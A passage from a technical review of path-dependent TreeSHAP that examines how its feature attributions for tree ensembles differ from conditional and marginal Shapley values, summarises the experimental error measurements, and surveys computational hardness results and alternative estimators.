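A defender of the path-dependent method can reject implementation invariance. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced this axiom in 2017 for explanations of neural networks, and we don't have to apply it to trees. Someone who runs the tree with Fever at the root has to check for Fever before reaching a prediction, so two trees with different tests might deserve different explanations. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* gives this view some support, since it says there is no single correct way to treat omitted features and describes path-dependent values in terms of the fitted trees.

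This defence has some merit for a developer who wants to know how a particular tree reaches its output, but the attributions are a poor guide to the tree's structure. With Fever at the root and Cough below it, Fever gets 38 points if the symptoms agree with probability 0.9. If they agree with probability 0.1, Fever gets only 22 and Cough gets 54. The order of the tests is the same in both cases, so the developer cannot infer it from the attributions and would learn more by looking at the tree.

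The defence would also justify what TreeSHAP's creators set out to correct. They rejected Saabas's method partly because the credit it gave a feature depended on the feature's position in the tree. That objection would be much weaker if position were a legitimate part of the explanation.

People affected by a model's decisions usually don't care how its tests are arranged. Yet two lenders whose models give every applicant the same score could, using path-dependent TreeSHAP, give the same rejected applicant different main reasons. A lender could also change the reasons on purpose. In the model that ignores Fever, adding a test for Fever at the root changes no prediction but raises Fever's attribution from 0 to 16. If the feature were the applicant's sex, removing a redundant test would hide it from an auditor who relied on these values. Liu and colleagues also call the dependence on a model's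 internals "concerning", particularly when the purpose is to explain a black box after training.

Some theoretical work also assumes that equal models get equal explanations. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, argues that the SHAP rankings of tree models with the same predictions converge as the data grow, whatever the trees' structure. The argument assumes that SHAP values depend only on the model's input-output mapping and the feature distribution. This holds for conditional and marginal Shapley values, but not for path-dependent ones, as the examples above show.

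In support of the claim, Thackshanaramana reports a perfect rank correlation between the explanations of XGBoost models trained on identical data with different random seeds. This is weak evidence, because XGBoost's default settings sample neither rows nor features, so changing the seed probably produced the same trees. A proper test would compare trees that have different structures but compute the same function, as both counterexamples do.

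### What to call the quantity

Implementation invariance is also a simple check on the label "conditional expectation". The formula $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ does not depend on which tree represents $f$, so any quantity that differs between two trees with the same $f$ cannot be this expectation. Some papers from 2026 still use the label, including *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, even though it lists implementation invariance as an axiom. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* states that neither variant of TreeSHAP assumes independent features. This is true in that cover ratios reflect some of the dependence between features, but the path-dependent variant's values match either target only if the features are independent or the tree is favorable.

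Mohammadi and colleagues avoid the problem by using the term "path-dependent (cover-based) value function", which describes the procedure without implying that it computes a particular expectation. Wettenstein and colleagues say the method is the most widely used variant because it is efficient to compute.

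## How large is the error in experiments?

Hand-built trees prove that the error exists, but their builders can make it as large as they like. Measuring the error in trained models requires correct values for comparison. For the conditional target, researchers can't compute these exactly from real data because the true feature distribution is unknown. They therefore simulate data from a known distribution, train a tree model on the data, and compute the exact values from that distribution.

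The main experiments come from four papers that each propose a rival estimator. This gave the researchers a reason to look for large errors, so the details of each design matter.

### Errors against conditional values

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2021), in the published version of their paper on dependent features, tested TreeSHAP as an estimator of conditional Shapley values. They simulated 2,000 training examples with three features and produced the outcome by adding one step function per feature and a little noise. They trained an XGBoost model with 50 rounds of boosting and explained 100 new cases. Ten repetitions gave 1,000 explained cases in total. The measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error over all $M$ features and $n$ cases:

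$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{Mn}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\phi_{j,\text{true}}^{(i)} - \phi_{j,\text{estimated}}^{(i)}\bigr|$$

Their baseline was Kernel SHAP, a general-purpose method that draws the unknown features without regard to the known ones. It estimates marginal values, so its error measures how much accuracy a method loses by ignoring dependence. TreeSHAP did only slightly better than this baseline when the features had a normal distribution or a skewed one with heavy tails, and it did worse when the data formed two separate clusters. Aas and colleagues called this surprising, since TreeSHAP is supposed to handle dependence better than Kernel SHAP.

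With ten normally distributed features, TreeSHAP was slightly ahead of the baseline under weak and moderate dependence and behind it under strong dependence. For ten skewed features, the paper gives exact figures. The error was 1.182 for Kernel SHAP, 1.181 for TreeSHAP, and 0.199 for the best of the new methods. Even a method that wrongly assumed a normal distribution had an error of only 0.377. (The paper also prints a "skill score" of 0.014 for TreeSHAP, where 0 means no improvement on the baseline. The rounded errors imply a score of about 0.001, but both figures are negligible.)

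TreeSHAP and Kernel SHAP were equally far from the conditional values on average, but they may still have returned different values. The experiment's design may partly explain why TreeSHAP gained so little over Kernel SHAP. The outcome was a sum of separate effects, which boosted trees can represent with few interactions between features, and TreeSHAP gives exactly the marginal values for a tree that tests only one feature.

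A participant in *TreeSHAP for conditional expectations of variable subsets* suspected that boosting caused the error and tried to repeat the normal-distribution test with random forests. TreeSHAP did somewhat better on random forests than on XGBoost, and better still on forests with extra randomness in their splits. It still did not do as well as the method that assumes a normal distribution. The participant described these as early attempts and gave no error figures, so they are weak evidence that the type of ensemble matters.

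Amoukou and colleagues used a simpler design. They simulated 10,000 examples with five normally distributed features, each pair with a correlation of 0.7. The outcome was a weighted sum of the features, with weights of 6.49, −2.44, −2.11, −4.29 and 3.46. They trained a tree model on these data and explained 1,000 new cases. Their measure adds up the relative errors of the five features:

$$\text{relative absolute error} = \sum_{j=1}^{5}\frac{|\phi_{j,\text{true}} - \phi_{j,\text{estimated}}|}{|\phi_{j,\text{true}}|}$$

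The average was 3.31 for TreeSHAP and 0.90 for the paper's own Leaf estimator, which replaces the cover ratios with counts that take the known features into account. The measure is a sum over features, so the average error per feature is 66% for TreeSHAP and 18% for the Leaf estimator. TreeSHAP's error is similar in the Fever and Cough tree. If the two symptoms have a correlation of 0.7, so that they agree with probability 0.85, each attribution is off by 14 points from a correct value of 23, or 61%.

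If a feature's true value is close to 0, its relative error can be very large even when the estimate is only slightly off. A few such cases may account for much of the 3.31. This problem affects the comparison between the two estimators less, since both errors have the same denominators.

The paper also measures how many of the three highest and three lowest attributions each method identifies. TreeSHAP found 86% of them and the Leaf estimator 94%. Picking three of the five features at random would find 60% on average, so 86% is less impressive than it looks. TreeSHAP gets an average of about 0.4 features wrong in each list of three, compared with 0.2 for the Leaf estimator.

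Two problems in the paper make the experiment harder to interpret. The main text calls the model a random forest, but the supplement calls it a scikit-learn decision tree with default settings. A single tree is an unfavorable test for TreeSHAP because the errors of many trees can partly cancel. The paper also prints the covariance matrix as $\rho J + (\rho - 1)I$, where $J$ is a matrix of ones and $I$ is the identity matrix. With $\rho = 0.7$, every feature would have a variance of 0.4 and every pair a covariance of 0.7, which is impossible. The intended formula is presumably $\rho J + (1 - \rho)I$, which gives variances of 1 and correlations of 0.7.

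Amoukou and colleagues then varied the correlation from 0 to 0.99. TreeSHAP did well when the features were independent, but did worse than the Leaf estimator as the correlation rose. These results agree with the theory, but the paper presents them only as a graph.

### Credit for features that the model does not use

TreeSHAP gives no credit to informative features that the trees never test, which causes part of its error relative to conditional values. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* measures the effect with simulated data. In its linear scenario, the outcome is a weighted sum of ten of the thirteen features. Of the three unused features, $X_9$ and $X_{10}$ are correlated with used ones, and $X_{11}$ is independent of all the others.

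The study compares the importance of each feature over a whole dataset of 20,000 examples, as a percentage of the total. The following results are for a correlation of 0.9 within groups of related features:

| Feature | Weight in the formula | Conditional benchmark | TreeSHAP | Marginal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_7$ | 1.8 | 8.47 | 12.85 | 14.71 |
| $X_8$ | 1.8 | 8.09 | 13.26 | 14.57 |
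| $X_4$ | 1.0 | 9.50 | 6.21 | 7.39 |
| $X_6$ | 0.5 | 6.74 | 2.57 | 3.66 |
| $X_9$ | 0 | 5.47 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| $X_{10}$ | 0 | 3.74 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| $X_{11}$ | 0 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Together, $X_9$ and $X_{10}$ should receive more than 9% of the importance, but TreeSHAP gives them only 0.13%, which probably comes from a few trees that split on these features. Like the marginal approximation, TreeSHAP also gives too much credit to features with large weights and too little to features with small weights.

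To summarize such differences, the study divides the squared errors by the squared benchmark values:

$$\text{error} = \frac{\sum_i (\phi_i - \hat\phi_i)^2}{\sum_i \phi_i^2}$$

By this measure, the error at a correlation of 0.9 is 0.151 for TreeSHAP and 0.160 for the marginal approximation. The study's own method, which fits extra models to estimate the branch probabilities, has an error of 0.0002. The table below adds other correlations and a scenario with interactions, where the outcome is $X_1 + X_2^2 + X_1X_2 + X_3X_5$:

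| Correlation | Linear, TreeSHAP | Linear, marginal | Interaction, TreeSHAP | Interaction, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.028 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.049 | 0.011 |
| 0.75 | 0.051 | 0.073 | 0.036 | 0.067 |
| 0.9 | 0.151 | 0.160 | 0.179 | 0.260 |
| 0.99 | 0.325 | 0.254 | 0.573 | 0.503 |

In the linear scenario, TreeSHAP is somewhat closer to the benchmark than the marginal approximation at moderate correlations, but further from it at a correlation of 0.99. Aas and colleagues found the same reversal with ten normally distributed features. Partial conditioning therefore seems to reduce the error slightly when dependence is moderate and increase it when dependence is extreme.

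The comparison is not quite fair to TreeSHAP, because even a perfect explanation would show an error. The benchmark divides up the variance of the model's output, whereas the TreeSHAP score is the average absolute attribution. For example, if two independent features have weights of 2 and 1 in a linear model, their shares of the variance are 80% and 20%, but their shares of the average absolute attribution are 67% and 33%.

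TreeSHAP has no systematic error when features are independent, so this mismatch should account for much of the error measured in that case. In the linear scenario that error is only 0.004, so the mismatch is unlikely to explain the error of 0.151 at a correlation of 0.9. It also cannot explain the missing credit for $X_9$ and $X_{10}$, which should be well above 0 by either measure. The mismatch is a more serious concern in the interaction scenario, where the error is already 0.028 with independent features and hardly changes up to a correlation of 0.75. In that scenario, only the much larger errors at 0.9 and 0.99 are clear evidence that TreeSHAP fails.

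The linear benchmark also describes the formula that generated the data, while TreeSHAP explains trees that only approximate that formula. At a correlation of 0.99, TreeSHAP gives 18.82% of the importance to $X_8$ and 6.15% to $X_7$, although both have a weight of 1.8 and a benchmark importance of about 6.7%. Part of this imbalance may come from training, because a greedy learner can favor one of two nearly identical features. The error of 0.325 therefore probably overstates the error that TreeSHAP itself introduces.

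*Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* also includes a second test, which avoids the mismatch of measures by comparing the attributions for 1,000 individual predictions with their true conditional values. It uses the interaction scenario and applies TreeSHAP to a random forest and two XGBoost models, one of which samples 60% of the features for each tree. With independent features, the TreeSHAP values are close to the true ones for all three models. They scatter more as the correlation rises, so neither a random forest nor feature sampling removes the problem. The paper plots these results but gives no error figures.

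The results for a competing method can depend heavily on who runs it. The same study includes an estimator modeled on the one that Aas and colleagues call empirical, which had a much smaller error than TreeSHAP in their own test. In this study's linear scenario, the estimator's error is 0.328 at a correlation of 0.9, more than twice that of TreeSHAP, and 0.380 even with independent features.

### Errors against marginal values

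An experiment that measures error against conditional values cannot separate the effect of the faulty weights from the difference between the marginal and conditional value functions. Even a method that computed marginal values perfectly would have large errors in the tests above. Liu and colleagues instead measure error against the marginal values of the fitted model, so a method that estimates those values correctly should have an error of 0.

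The paper that introduced FastPD, an estimator that averages over a background sample, simulated two normally distributed features with variance 1 and a correlation of only 0.3. The outcome was $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$ plus noise. In each of 100 repetitions, the researchers tuned an XGBoost model on 500 or 5,000 examples and calculated the mean squared error of the attributions for $X_1$. TreeSHAP's error did not shrink with more data, while FastPD's error fell substantially as its background sample grew.

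The formula for the outcome may explain why such a modest correlation is enough. If only $X_1$ is known, the marginal expectation is $x_1$. The expected value of $X_2$ given $X_1 = x_1$ is $0.3x_1$, so the conditional expectation is $x_1 + 0.3x_1 + 0.6x_1^2$. The two expectations are equal at $x_1 = 0$, but at $x_1 = 2$ the marginal expectation is 2 and the conditional expectation is 5.

Take a case where both features equal 2. The prediction is 12 and the average output is 0.6, so by symmetry each feature should receive half of the difference, or 5.7. Suppose that a method mixed the two value functions, as TreeSHAP does in the Fever and Cough tree, and used the conditional expectation for $X_1$ and the marginal one for $X_2$. The attributions would be

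$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12[(5-0.6)+(12-2)] = 7.2, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12[(2-0.6)+(12-5)] = 4.2$$

which is an error of 26% for each feature. A real ensemble combines trees with different orders of tests, so its error can be smaller. For a typical case near the center of the data, the two expectations hardly differ. This fits another result of Liu and colleagues, who found that a path-based estimate of the separate effect of $X_1$ was worst away from the center.

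The error measurements were repeated with eight features. At pairwise correlations of 0.7, TreeSHAP did noticeably worse. At correlations of 0, it was reliable, though still less accurate than FastPD.

### Real datasets

Simulations in which every pair of features has a correlation of 0.7 probably have stronger dependence than most real data. In the mortgage data of Aas and colleagues, most pairs among the 28 features had rank correlations close to 0, but some groups of features were highly correlated with each other. In such data, the average error over all features can be small even if the error within a group is large.

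In one example with real data, TreeSHAP's results differed little from those of other methods. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* trained an XGBoost model to predict hourly bike rentals and ranked nine features with four methods, including TreeSHAP and the study's own estimator of conditional importance. All four methods ranked the hour of the day first, and the ranks of most other features differed by no more than two places. However, the researchers had first removed the "feels like" temperature and the season because these largely duplicated the temperature and the month. This removed some of the strongest dependence, so the example is weak evidence of how much the methods would differ on data that still contain such duplicates.

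Liu and colleagues ran a much larger test on 96 public datasets. They could use these datasets because computing marginal values requires only the model and the available data, not the true distribution. They tested Friedman's older path method, which weights branches by the same cover ratios as TreeSHAP, and compared components of the prediction rather than Shapley values. A component is the separate effect of one feature or the additional effect of a combination of features, and its importance is its average absolute size over the dataset.

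In 33 of the 96 datasets, the path method's importances differed by more than 30% from those that FastPD computed with all the data. A dataset apparently counts if at least one of its leading components differed by that much. When FastPD used only 50 background rows, its importances differed by more than 30% in 18 datasets, and with 100 rows, in 9. The path weights therefore caused more error than estimating the marginal values from as few as 50 rows.

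The results for individual datasets vary widely:

| Dataset | Component | FastPD, all data | Path method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | latitude | 93,530 | 53,530 | −43% |
| California housing | latitude with longitude | 82,130 | 48,730 | −41% |
| Abalone | shucked weight | 1.26 | 0.86 | −32% |
| Abalone | shucked with whole weight | 0.86 | 0.45 | −48% |
| Fish toxicity | solubility in fat | 0.45 | 0.58 | +30% |
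| Concrete strength | blast-furnace slag | 2.70 | 2.43 | −10% |
| Brazilian houses | area | 1,320 | 1,320 | 0% |

The largest errors in the table occur in datasets where we would expect features to be strongly dependent. Latitude and longitude are closely related in the California data because the state runs diagonally from northwest to southeast, and the abalone data include several weight measurements for each animal. The trees in the Brazilian houses model have only one split, and the path method and FastPD always agree on such trees.

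Large errors in the sizes of components do not always change their ranking. The four leading components of the abalone model keep their order despite errors of up to 48%. The order also stays the same for fish toxicity, but the top component's lead over the next one grows from 4% to 41%.

These figures do not directly measure TreeSHAP's error. A Shapley value adds a feature's separate effect to half of each two-way interaction and smaller shares of the larger ones, so errors in these components can add up or cancel. The importances are also averages over a whole dataset, where overestimates for some cases can offset underestimates for others, so attributions for individual cases may be further off than the table suggests. Tree depth also affects the error. Liu and colleagues tuned it between 1 and 5, whereas XGBoost's default limit is 6, which leaves more room for paths that test several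 related features.

A lender who must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision would need to know how often the error changes the top features in an individual case. The test on 96 datasets does not measure this. The 86% figure from Amoukou and colleagues is the closest available measure, but it is for the conditional target and a simulated model with five strongly correlated features. On present evidence, the typical error rate for such rankings in practice is unknown.

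Liu and colleagues also give an example in which the path method would change what an analyst concludes. They trained an XGBoost model on the Adult census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and examined how the effect of age depends on a person's position in the family. According to FastPD, being of prime working age slightly raises the prediction for husbands, beyond the separate effects of age and family position, while for wives this additional effect is close to zero or slightly negative. The path method estimates it as zero for both, which suggests that age affects the predicted incomes of husbands and wives in the same way. They chose this example because it is particularly illustrative, so it doesn't show how often such differences occur.

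## Can conditional Shapley values be computed correctly for tree ensembles?

Path-dependent TreeSHAP doesn't compute conditional Shapley values correctly because its branch weights don't account for some of what we know about the case. Using the correct conditional probabilities would fix this, but it is difficult for two reasons. First, the Shapley formula sums $v(S)$ over exponentially many coalitions, and there may be no shortcut when features are dependent. Second, even a single $v(S)$ requires a conditional distribution that we don't know and have to estimate from a limited number of rows.

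### Why the exact calculation is hard

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it could be used to solve, in polynomial time, every yes-or-no problem whose "yes" answers are quick to check. It is #P-hard if such an algorithm could be used to count the solutions to each of these problems, which is at least as hard as deciding whether a solution exists. Most computer scientists believe that neither kind of problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

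With independent features, tree ensembles are on the easy side. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* proves that computing Shapley values under independence is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output. For a tree, the average output is a simple sum over leaves. The proof gets the sums over coalitions from the average output under altered distributions. Take $M$ yes-or-no features, let $p_j$ be the probability that feature $j$ has the same value as in the case, and replace each $p_j$ by $(p_j+z)/(1+z)$ for some positive number $z$. If $\mathbb{E}_z[f]$ is the new average output and $v_k$ is the sum of $v(S)$ over all coalitions of size $k$, then

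$$\sum_{k=0}^{M} z^k\, v_k = (1+z)^M\, \mathbb{E}_z[f]$$

If Fever and Cough are independent and each is present in half of all patients, the right-hand side for the tree that predicts 80 for patients with both is $80(\tfrac12+z)^2 = 20 + 80z + 80z^2$. Each coefficient is the sum of the values for coalitions of one size, with 20 for the empty coalition, 40 + 40 for the single symptoms and 80 for both. In general, $M+1$ different values of $z$ give enough equations to find all the sums. Repeating this with one feature fixed at each of its values gives that feature's Shapley value.

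Computing conditional Shapley values can be NP-hard when features are dependent, even for a model that only returns the value of one feature. The proof uses a naive Bayes distribution, in which one feature influences all the others, which are otherwise independent. For example, an infection may make each of several symptoms more likely. Suppose the model returns 1 for infected patients and 0 for others, and we want the infection's Shapley value for a patient who has the infection and all the symptoms.

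The proof turns number partitioning into this question. Number partitioning is the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums. Each symptom stands for one number and is evidence for the infection in proportion to that number. We can choose the probabilities so that the infection is almost certain if the known symptoms' numbers add up to more than half the total, and almost ruled out otherwise. Learning of the infection then adds almost 1 to the expected output if the known symptoms' numbers add up to half the total or less, and almost 0 otherwise.

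Each coalition of symptoms can be paired with the coalition of all the remaining symptoms, which has the same Shapley weight. If no equal division exists, exactly one coalition in each pair adds up to more than half the total, so the infection's Shapley value is about 1/2. If an equal division exists, neither of its two groups exceeds half, and the value is higher. The value is 1/2 for the numbers 1, 1 and 4, which have no equal division, and 7/12 for 1, 2 and 3, where 1 + 2 = 3. An algorithm that computed Shapley values exactly would therefore solve number partitioning.

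*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* proves that computing exact conditional Shapley values is #P-hard even when the distribution is just the training data, which contain a limited number of rows. Each $v(S)$ is easy to compute, because it is the average prediction over the rows that match the case on the features in $S$. But different coalitions match different rows, and adding up their contributions is equivalent to counting combinations of rows and features in which every chosen row matches the case on every chosen feature, which is #P-hard. Unless #P-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time, which is generally believed to be impossible, TreeSHAP cannot be modified to compute exact conditional values over the training data in polynomial time.

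### Which kinds of dependence are manageable

Conditional Shapley values can be computed efficiently under some kinds of dependence. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2024) gives a polynomial-time method for decision trees with yes-or-no features and outputs when the features form a Markov chain. In a Markov chain, the features have a fixed order, and each depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. The assumption may suit repeated measurements of the same quantity, but a typical table of patient or customer data has no such order.

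The method stops working when something unobserved links the features. In a hidden Markov model, features depend on a chain of unobserved states. A single unobserved infection that causes all the symptoms is a special case. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, prove that conditional Shapley values are #P-hard to compute under these distributions, even for a single decision tree. Marginal Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time under the same distributions, both for single trees and for regression ensembles, so the hardness comes from conditioning on the known features and not from dependence alone.

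Ensembles that vote are an exception. If each tree votes for a class and the output is the winning class, both kinds of value are hard to compute, even when the features are independent. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) gives an algorithm for independent features that goes through every combination of one path from each tree. With 64 leaves per tree, there are 262,144 combinations for three trees and about $10^{18}$ for ten. Explaining a sum over trees, such as the log odds of an XGBoost classifier, avoids this problem.

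(Both papers by Marzouk and de la Higuera describe TreeSHAP as an algorithm for marginal values. This is true of interventional TreeSHAP but not of the path-dependent version.)

### Why good approximations are still possible

Hardness results are about computing exact values in the worst case as the number of features grows. With 12 features there are only 4,096 coalitions, so a computer can go through all of them.

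With many features, the hard cases can depend on tiny differences. Suppose the infection has 100 symptoms, and the only equal division of their numbers puts 50 in each group. That division raises the infection's Shapley value by about $10^{-31}$, so an algorithm must be accurate to 31 decimal places to detect it, which is far more accuracy than an explanation needs. In a naive Bayes distribution, each $v(S)$ is quick to calculate, so we can estimate the Shapley value by averaging the infection's contribution over randomly drawn orders. Since each contribution lies between 0 and 1, 10,000 orders give a standard error of at most 0.005.

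In practice, most software samples coalitions instead of orders. It uses a second definition of Shapley values, as the numbers $\phi_j$ that make a simple sum fit $v(S)$ as closely as possible:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{S} \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}\,\Bigl(\phi_0 + \sum_{j\in S}\phi_j - v(S)\Bigr)^2$$

The weights are infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the fit must match $v(S)$ exactly there. The remaining weights are largest for very small and very large coalitions. The *shapr* package for R and Python (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) draws coalitions in proportion to these weights and adds the complement of each one. With a further correction to the weights, this approach matched the accuracy of standard sampling with 5% to 50% as many coalitions. The package can also keep adding coalitions until the estimated random error is small compared with the spread of the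 Shapley values.

Sampling reduces the number of coalitions but does nothing to correct $v(S)$ itself.

### Counting matching rows

Amoukou and colleagues propose two estimators that keep the tree's leaf values but replace the cover ratios with new counts from the training data. Their Discrete estimator is the direct one. For a leaf $\ell$, it calculates

$$\hat P(\ell \mid x_S) = \frac{N(\ell, x_S)}{N(x_S)}$$

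where $N(x_S)$ is the number of training rows that match the case on the known features, and $N(\ell, x_S)$ is the number of those that are in the leaf.

In the example with dependent symptoms, 200 of the 400 patients cough, and 180 of these also have a fever. If we know only that a patient coughs, the Discrete estimator therefore gives the correct value, 80 × 180/200 = 72, whichever symptom the tree tests first. Path-dependent TreeSHAP returned 40 when the tree tested for Fever first.

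Few rows match a case exactly on a continuous feature such as temperature, so Amoukou and colleagues first divide each feature into ten bins with equal numbers of rows. With $p$ features, this creates $10^p$ cells (printed as $p^{10}$ in the paper). If the features are independent and there are 10,000 rows, fixing four features leaves one matching row on average. Dependence leaves more matches for typical cases but fewer for unusual ones, which may be the cases that most need explaining. Binning therefore reduces the problem that Sundararajan and Najmi described, in which each case matches only itself, but doesn't remove it.

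Binning also changes the number of columns, since Amoukou and colleagues store each bin as a separate yes-or-no column. All the columns for one feature must count as a single player, because adding up their separate Shapley values gives a different result. For example, let Fever and Cough be independent, so that each should receive 30 points, and store Cough in two columns, "coughs" and "does not cough". Either column reveals the other, and Fever now comes after at least one of them in two-thirds of all orders instead of half. This raises Fever's share to 33.3 points and leaves 26.7 for the two Cough columns together. The same problem affects any categorical feature encoded this way, and Amoukou and colleagues warn that adding up the columns is the only option in TreeSHAP.

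### Counting rows in the same interval

The Leaf estimator uses wider intervals so that more rows match. It doesn't require them to have the same temperature as the patient, for instance, but only to satisfy the leaf's own conditions on the known features. Let $N(\ell)$ be the number of training rows in leaf $\ell$, and $N(\ell^S)$ the number of rows anywhere in the data that satisfy the leaf's conditions on the features in $S$. Then

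$$v_{\text{Leaf}}(S) = \frac{1}{Z(S)} \sum_{\ell} c_\ell\, \frac{N(\ell)}{N(\ell^S)}, \qquad Z(S) = \sum_{\ell} \frac{N(\ell)}{N(\ell^S)}$$

Both sums include only compatible leaves. A leaf is compatible if the case satisfies its conditions on the known features. The divisor $Z(S)$ is necessary because the fractions for different leaves are conditional on different events, so they may not add up to 1.

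We can test the formula on the tree that checks for Fever first and for Cough only among patients with Fever. Suppose that we know only that the patient coughs. For the leaf with value 80, the fraction is 180/200 = 0.9. The leaf for patients without Fever has no condition on Cough, so all 400 patients satisfy its conditions on known features, and its fraction is 200/400 = 0.5. The estimate is therefore 80 × 0.9/1.4 = 51.4. This is closer to the correct 72 than TreeSHAP's 40, but still wrong. The resulting attributions are:

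| | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | 38 | 6 |
| Leaf estimator | 32.3 | 11.7 |
| Leaf estimator, with a Cough test on both sides | 22 | 22 |
| Correct conditional values | 22 | 22 |

In the third row, the tree also tests for Cough among patients without Fever. This test leaves every prediction unchanged, but it reduces the fraction for the compatible no-Fever leaf to 20/200 = 0.1, the correct value. So the Leaf estimator also violates implementation invariance, although here the additional test improves its estimate but not TreeSHAP's.

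Amoukou and colleagues split the estimator's error into two parts. One comes from estimating probabilities from a finite sample, and it disappears as the sample grows. The other comes from conditioning on an interval instead of the exact value. It disappears if the leaves' diameters shrink to zero, so that all rows in a leaf are eventually almost identical to the case being explained.

This condition is demanding because the leaves must become narrow in every direction that matters. If a tree splits only on Cough, its leaves never become narrower in the direction of Fever. For the model that ignores Fever, the Leaf estimator therefore gives 0 points to Fever and 40 to Cough, whereas the correct conditional values are 16 and 24. Like TreeSHAP, it gives no credit to a feature that the trees never test. Boosted ensembles are particularly far from meeting the condition because they usually consist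 of shallow trees. With XGBoost's default depth limit of 6, the path to each leaf tests at most six features.

Ignoring the untested features also explains how the estimator gets around the hardness results. A leaf of depth $D$ involves at most $D$ features, so the algorithm needs at most $2^D$ coalitions per leaf, or 64 for a depth of 6, however many features the dataset has. (The algorithm as printed leaves out $Z(S)$, which depends on all compatible leaves at once and does not split into separate calculations for each leaf. Without it, the method can go badly wrong. If the three-leaf tree predicted 80 for everyone, $v(\text{Cough})$ would be 80 × 1.4 = 112.)

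Amoukou and colleagues timed both methods on XGBoost models with default settings:

| Dataset | Features | Cases explained | Leaf estimator | TreeSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census | 12 | 1,000 | 64 s | 3.3 s |
| Boston housing | 13 | 506 | 8.8 s | 0.13 s |
| Simulated linear data | 500 | 1,000 | 65 s | 0.10 s |

The Leaf estimator takes 19 times as long as TreeSHAP on the census data and more than 600 times as long on the simulated data, partly because it goes through the training data for every leaf, while TreeSHAP reads stored counts. Still, about a minute for 1,000 explanations is fast enough for many purposes. Users also need access to the training data, which TreeSHAP does not require.

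A participant in *TreeSHAP for conditional expectations of variable subsets* suggested a different way to choose the matching rows. The method collects the conditions on known features from every path the case could follow, then averages over the rows that satisfy all of them. In the Fever and Cough tree, this selects the 200 patients who cough and gives the correct 72. On seven features with correlations of 0.5, the participant found that the estimates generally agreed very well with the true conditional expectations, except in some extreme cases. The method seemed more accurate than the Leaf estimator until many features were known, when few rows satisfied all the conditions. These were informal tests of a few variants, so they show only that the idea is promising.

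### Predicting the outcome of each split

*Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* uses the chain rule to split a leaf's probability into one factor per test. It replaces TreeSHAP's cover ratios with the predictions of classifiers trained to predict each test's outcome from the known features. In the tree that tests for Fever first, a classifier at the root would estimate that 90% of patients who cough have a fever, so $v(\text{Cough})$ would be 72.

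Training classifiers for every split in a large ensemble would take too long, so the method first fits a single shallow tree to the model's predictions. This surrogate tree has a small additive model in each leaf, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, and not just a constant. The procedure then has four steps:

1. At each split, train a random forest to find the few features that best predict which way a row goes, for example three.
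2. Train a classifier for every non-empty combination of these features. With three features this makes seven classifiers, or eight models per split including the forest from the previous step.
3. For each coalition, multiply the predicted probabilities along each path. If none of the selected features is known, use the cover ratio.
4. Multiply each leaf's probability by its expected output given the known features, add up the results to get $v(S)$, and apply the Shapley formula.

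To save time, users can include only coalitions with at most $\gamma$ known or at most $\gamma$ unknown features. With 30 features and $\gamma = 2$, this reduces the number of coalitions from more than a billion to 932.

The method assumes that a small surrogate tree can approximate the whole ensemble and that a few features are enough to predict each split. Most of the paper's accuracy tests don't fully test the first assumption, because they fit the surrogate to the outputs of the formula that generated the data. In the test that explained an actual XGBoost classifier, the error at a correlation of 0.9 was 0.0013, compared with 0.0002 in the linear scenario. Both errors are far smaller than TreeSHAP's in the same tests.

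### Methods that use only the model's predictions

Many estimators of conditional Shapley values ignore the trees' structure and need only the training data and the model's predictions, so they work for any kind of model. Two tree ensembles with identical predictions therefore get the same explanation, apart from random variation. These methods can also give credit to informative features that the trees never test.

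One approach is to draw the unknown features from an estimate of their conditional distribution, run the model on the completed cases and average the outputs. The shapr package offers several ways to do this:

- The Gaussian method assumes that the features have a joint normal distribution. Their means and covariances then determine every conditional distribution. For example, if two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.7 and the first equals 2, the second has a mean of 1.4 and a variance of 0.51.
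- The copula method rescales each feature to a normal distribution, applies the Gaussian method and converts the results back. It handles skewed features but still assumes a normal pattern of dependence.
- The empirical method gives each training row a weight that depends on how close it is to the case on the known features, and takes the unknown values from the rows with the largest weights.
- The conditional inference tree method grows a new tree for each coalition. This tree uses the known features to sort the rows into groups with similar unknown features, and the method draws from the group to which the case belongs.
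- The VAEAC method trains one neural network to fill in whichever features are missing, so it does not need a new model for each coalition.

The other approach is to estimate $v(S)$ directly with a regression that predicts the model's output from the known features. This works because the conditional expectation is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. For the coalition of Cough alone, the regression would estimate the average prediction for patients who cough, which is 72. Separate regression fits one model for each of the $2^M - 2$ coalitions that are neither empty nor full. Surrogate regression fits a single model for all of them, with additional inputs that indicate which features are known.

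### Comparing the estimators

Since the true conditional values are unknown for real data, researchers often use a substitute score, the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the estimate of $v(S)$:

$$\text{MSE}_v = \frac{1}{N_{\text{coal}}}\sum_{S}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x^{(i)}) - \hat v(S, x^{(i)})\bigr)^2$$

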